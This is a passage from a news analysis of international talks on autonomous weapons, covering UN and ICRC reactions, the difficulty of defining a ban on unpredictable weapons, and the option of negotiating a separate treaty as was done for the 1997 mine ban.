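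Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. According to A News, it urged states to adopt a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others. It also cited a resolution from the month before, in which 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiations on an instrument.

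A ban on unpredictable weapons would again raise the question about "adequately". The ICRC is unlikely to mean every weapon whose operator cannot foresee its individual actions, since it told the group in September that the law requires control over effects. A workable ban would have to specify how much evidence a state needs that a weapon's effects will be lawful, and under what conditions the state must gather that evidence.

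States that want such a ban could also negotiate elsewhere. After failing to get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through this convention, a group of governments concluded one outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything these three would accept in Geneva, but it would probably not bind them either.
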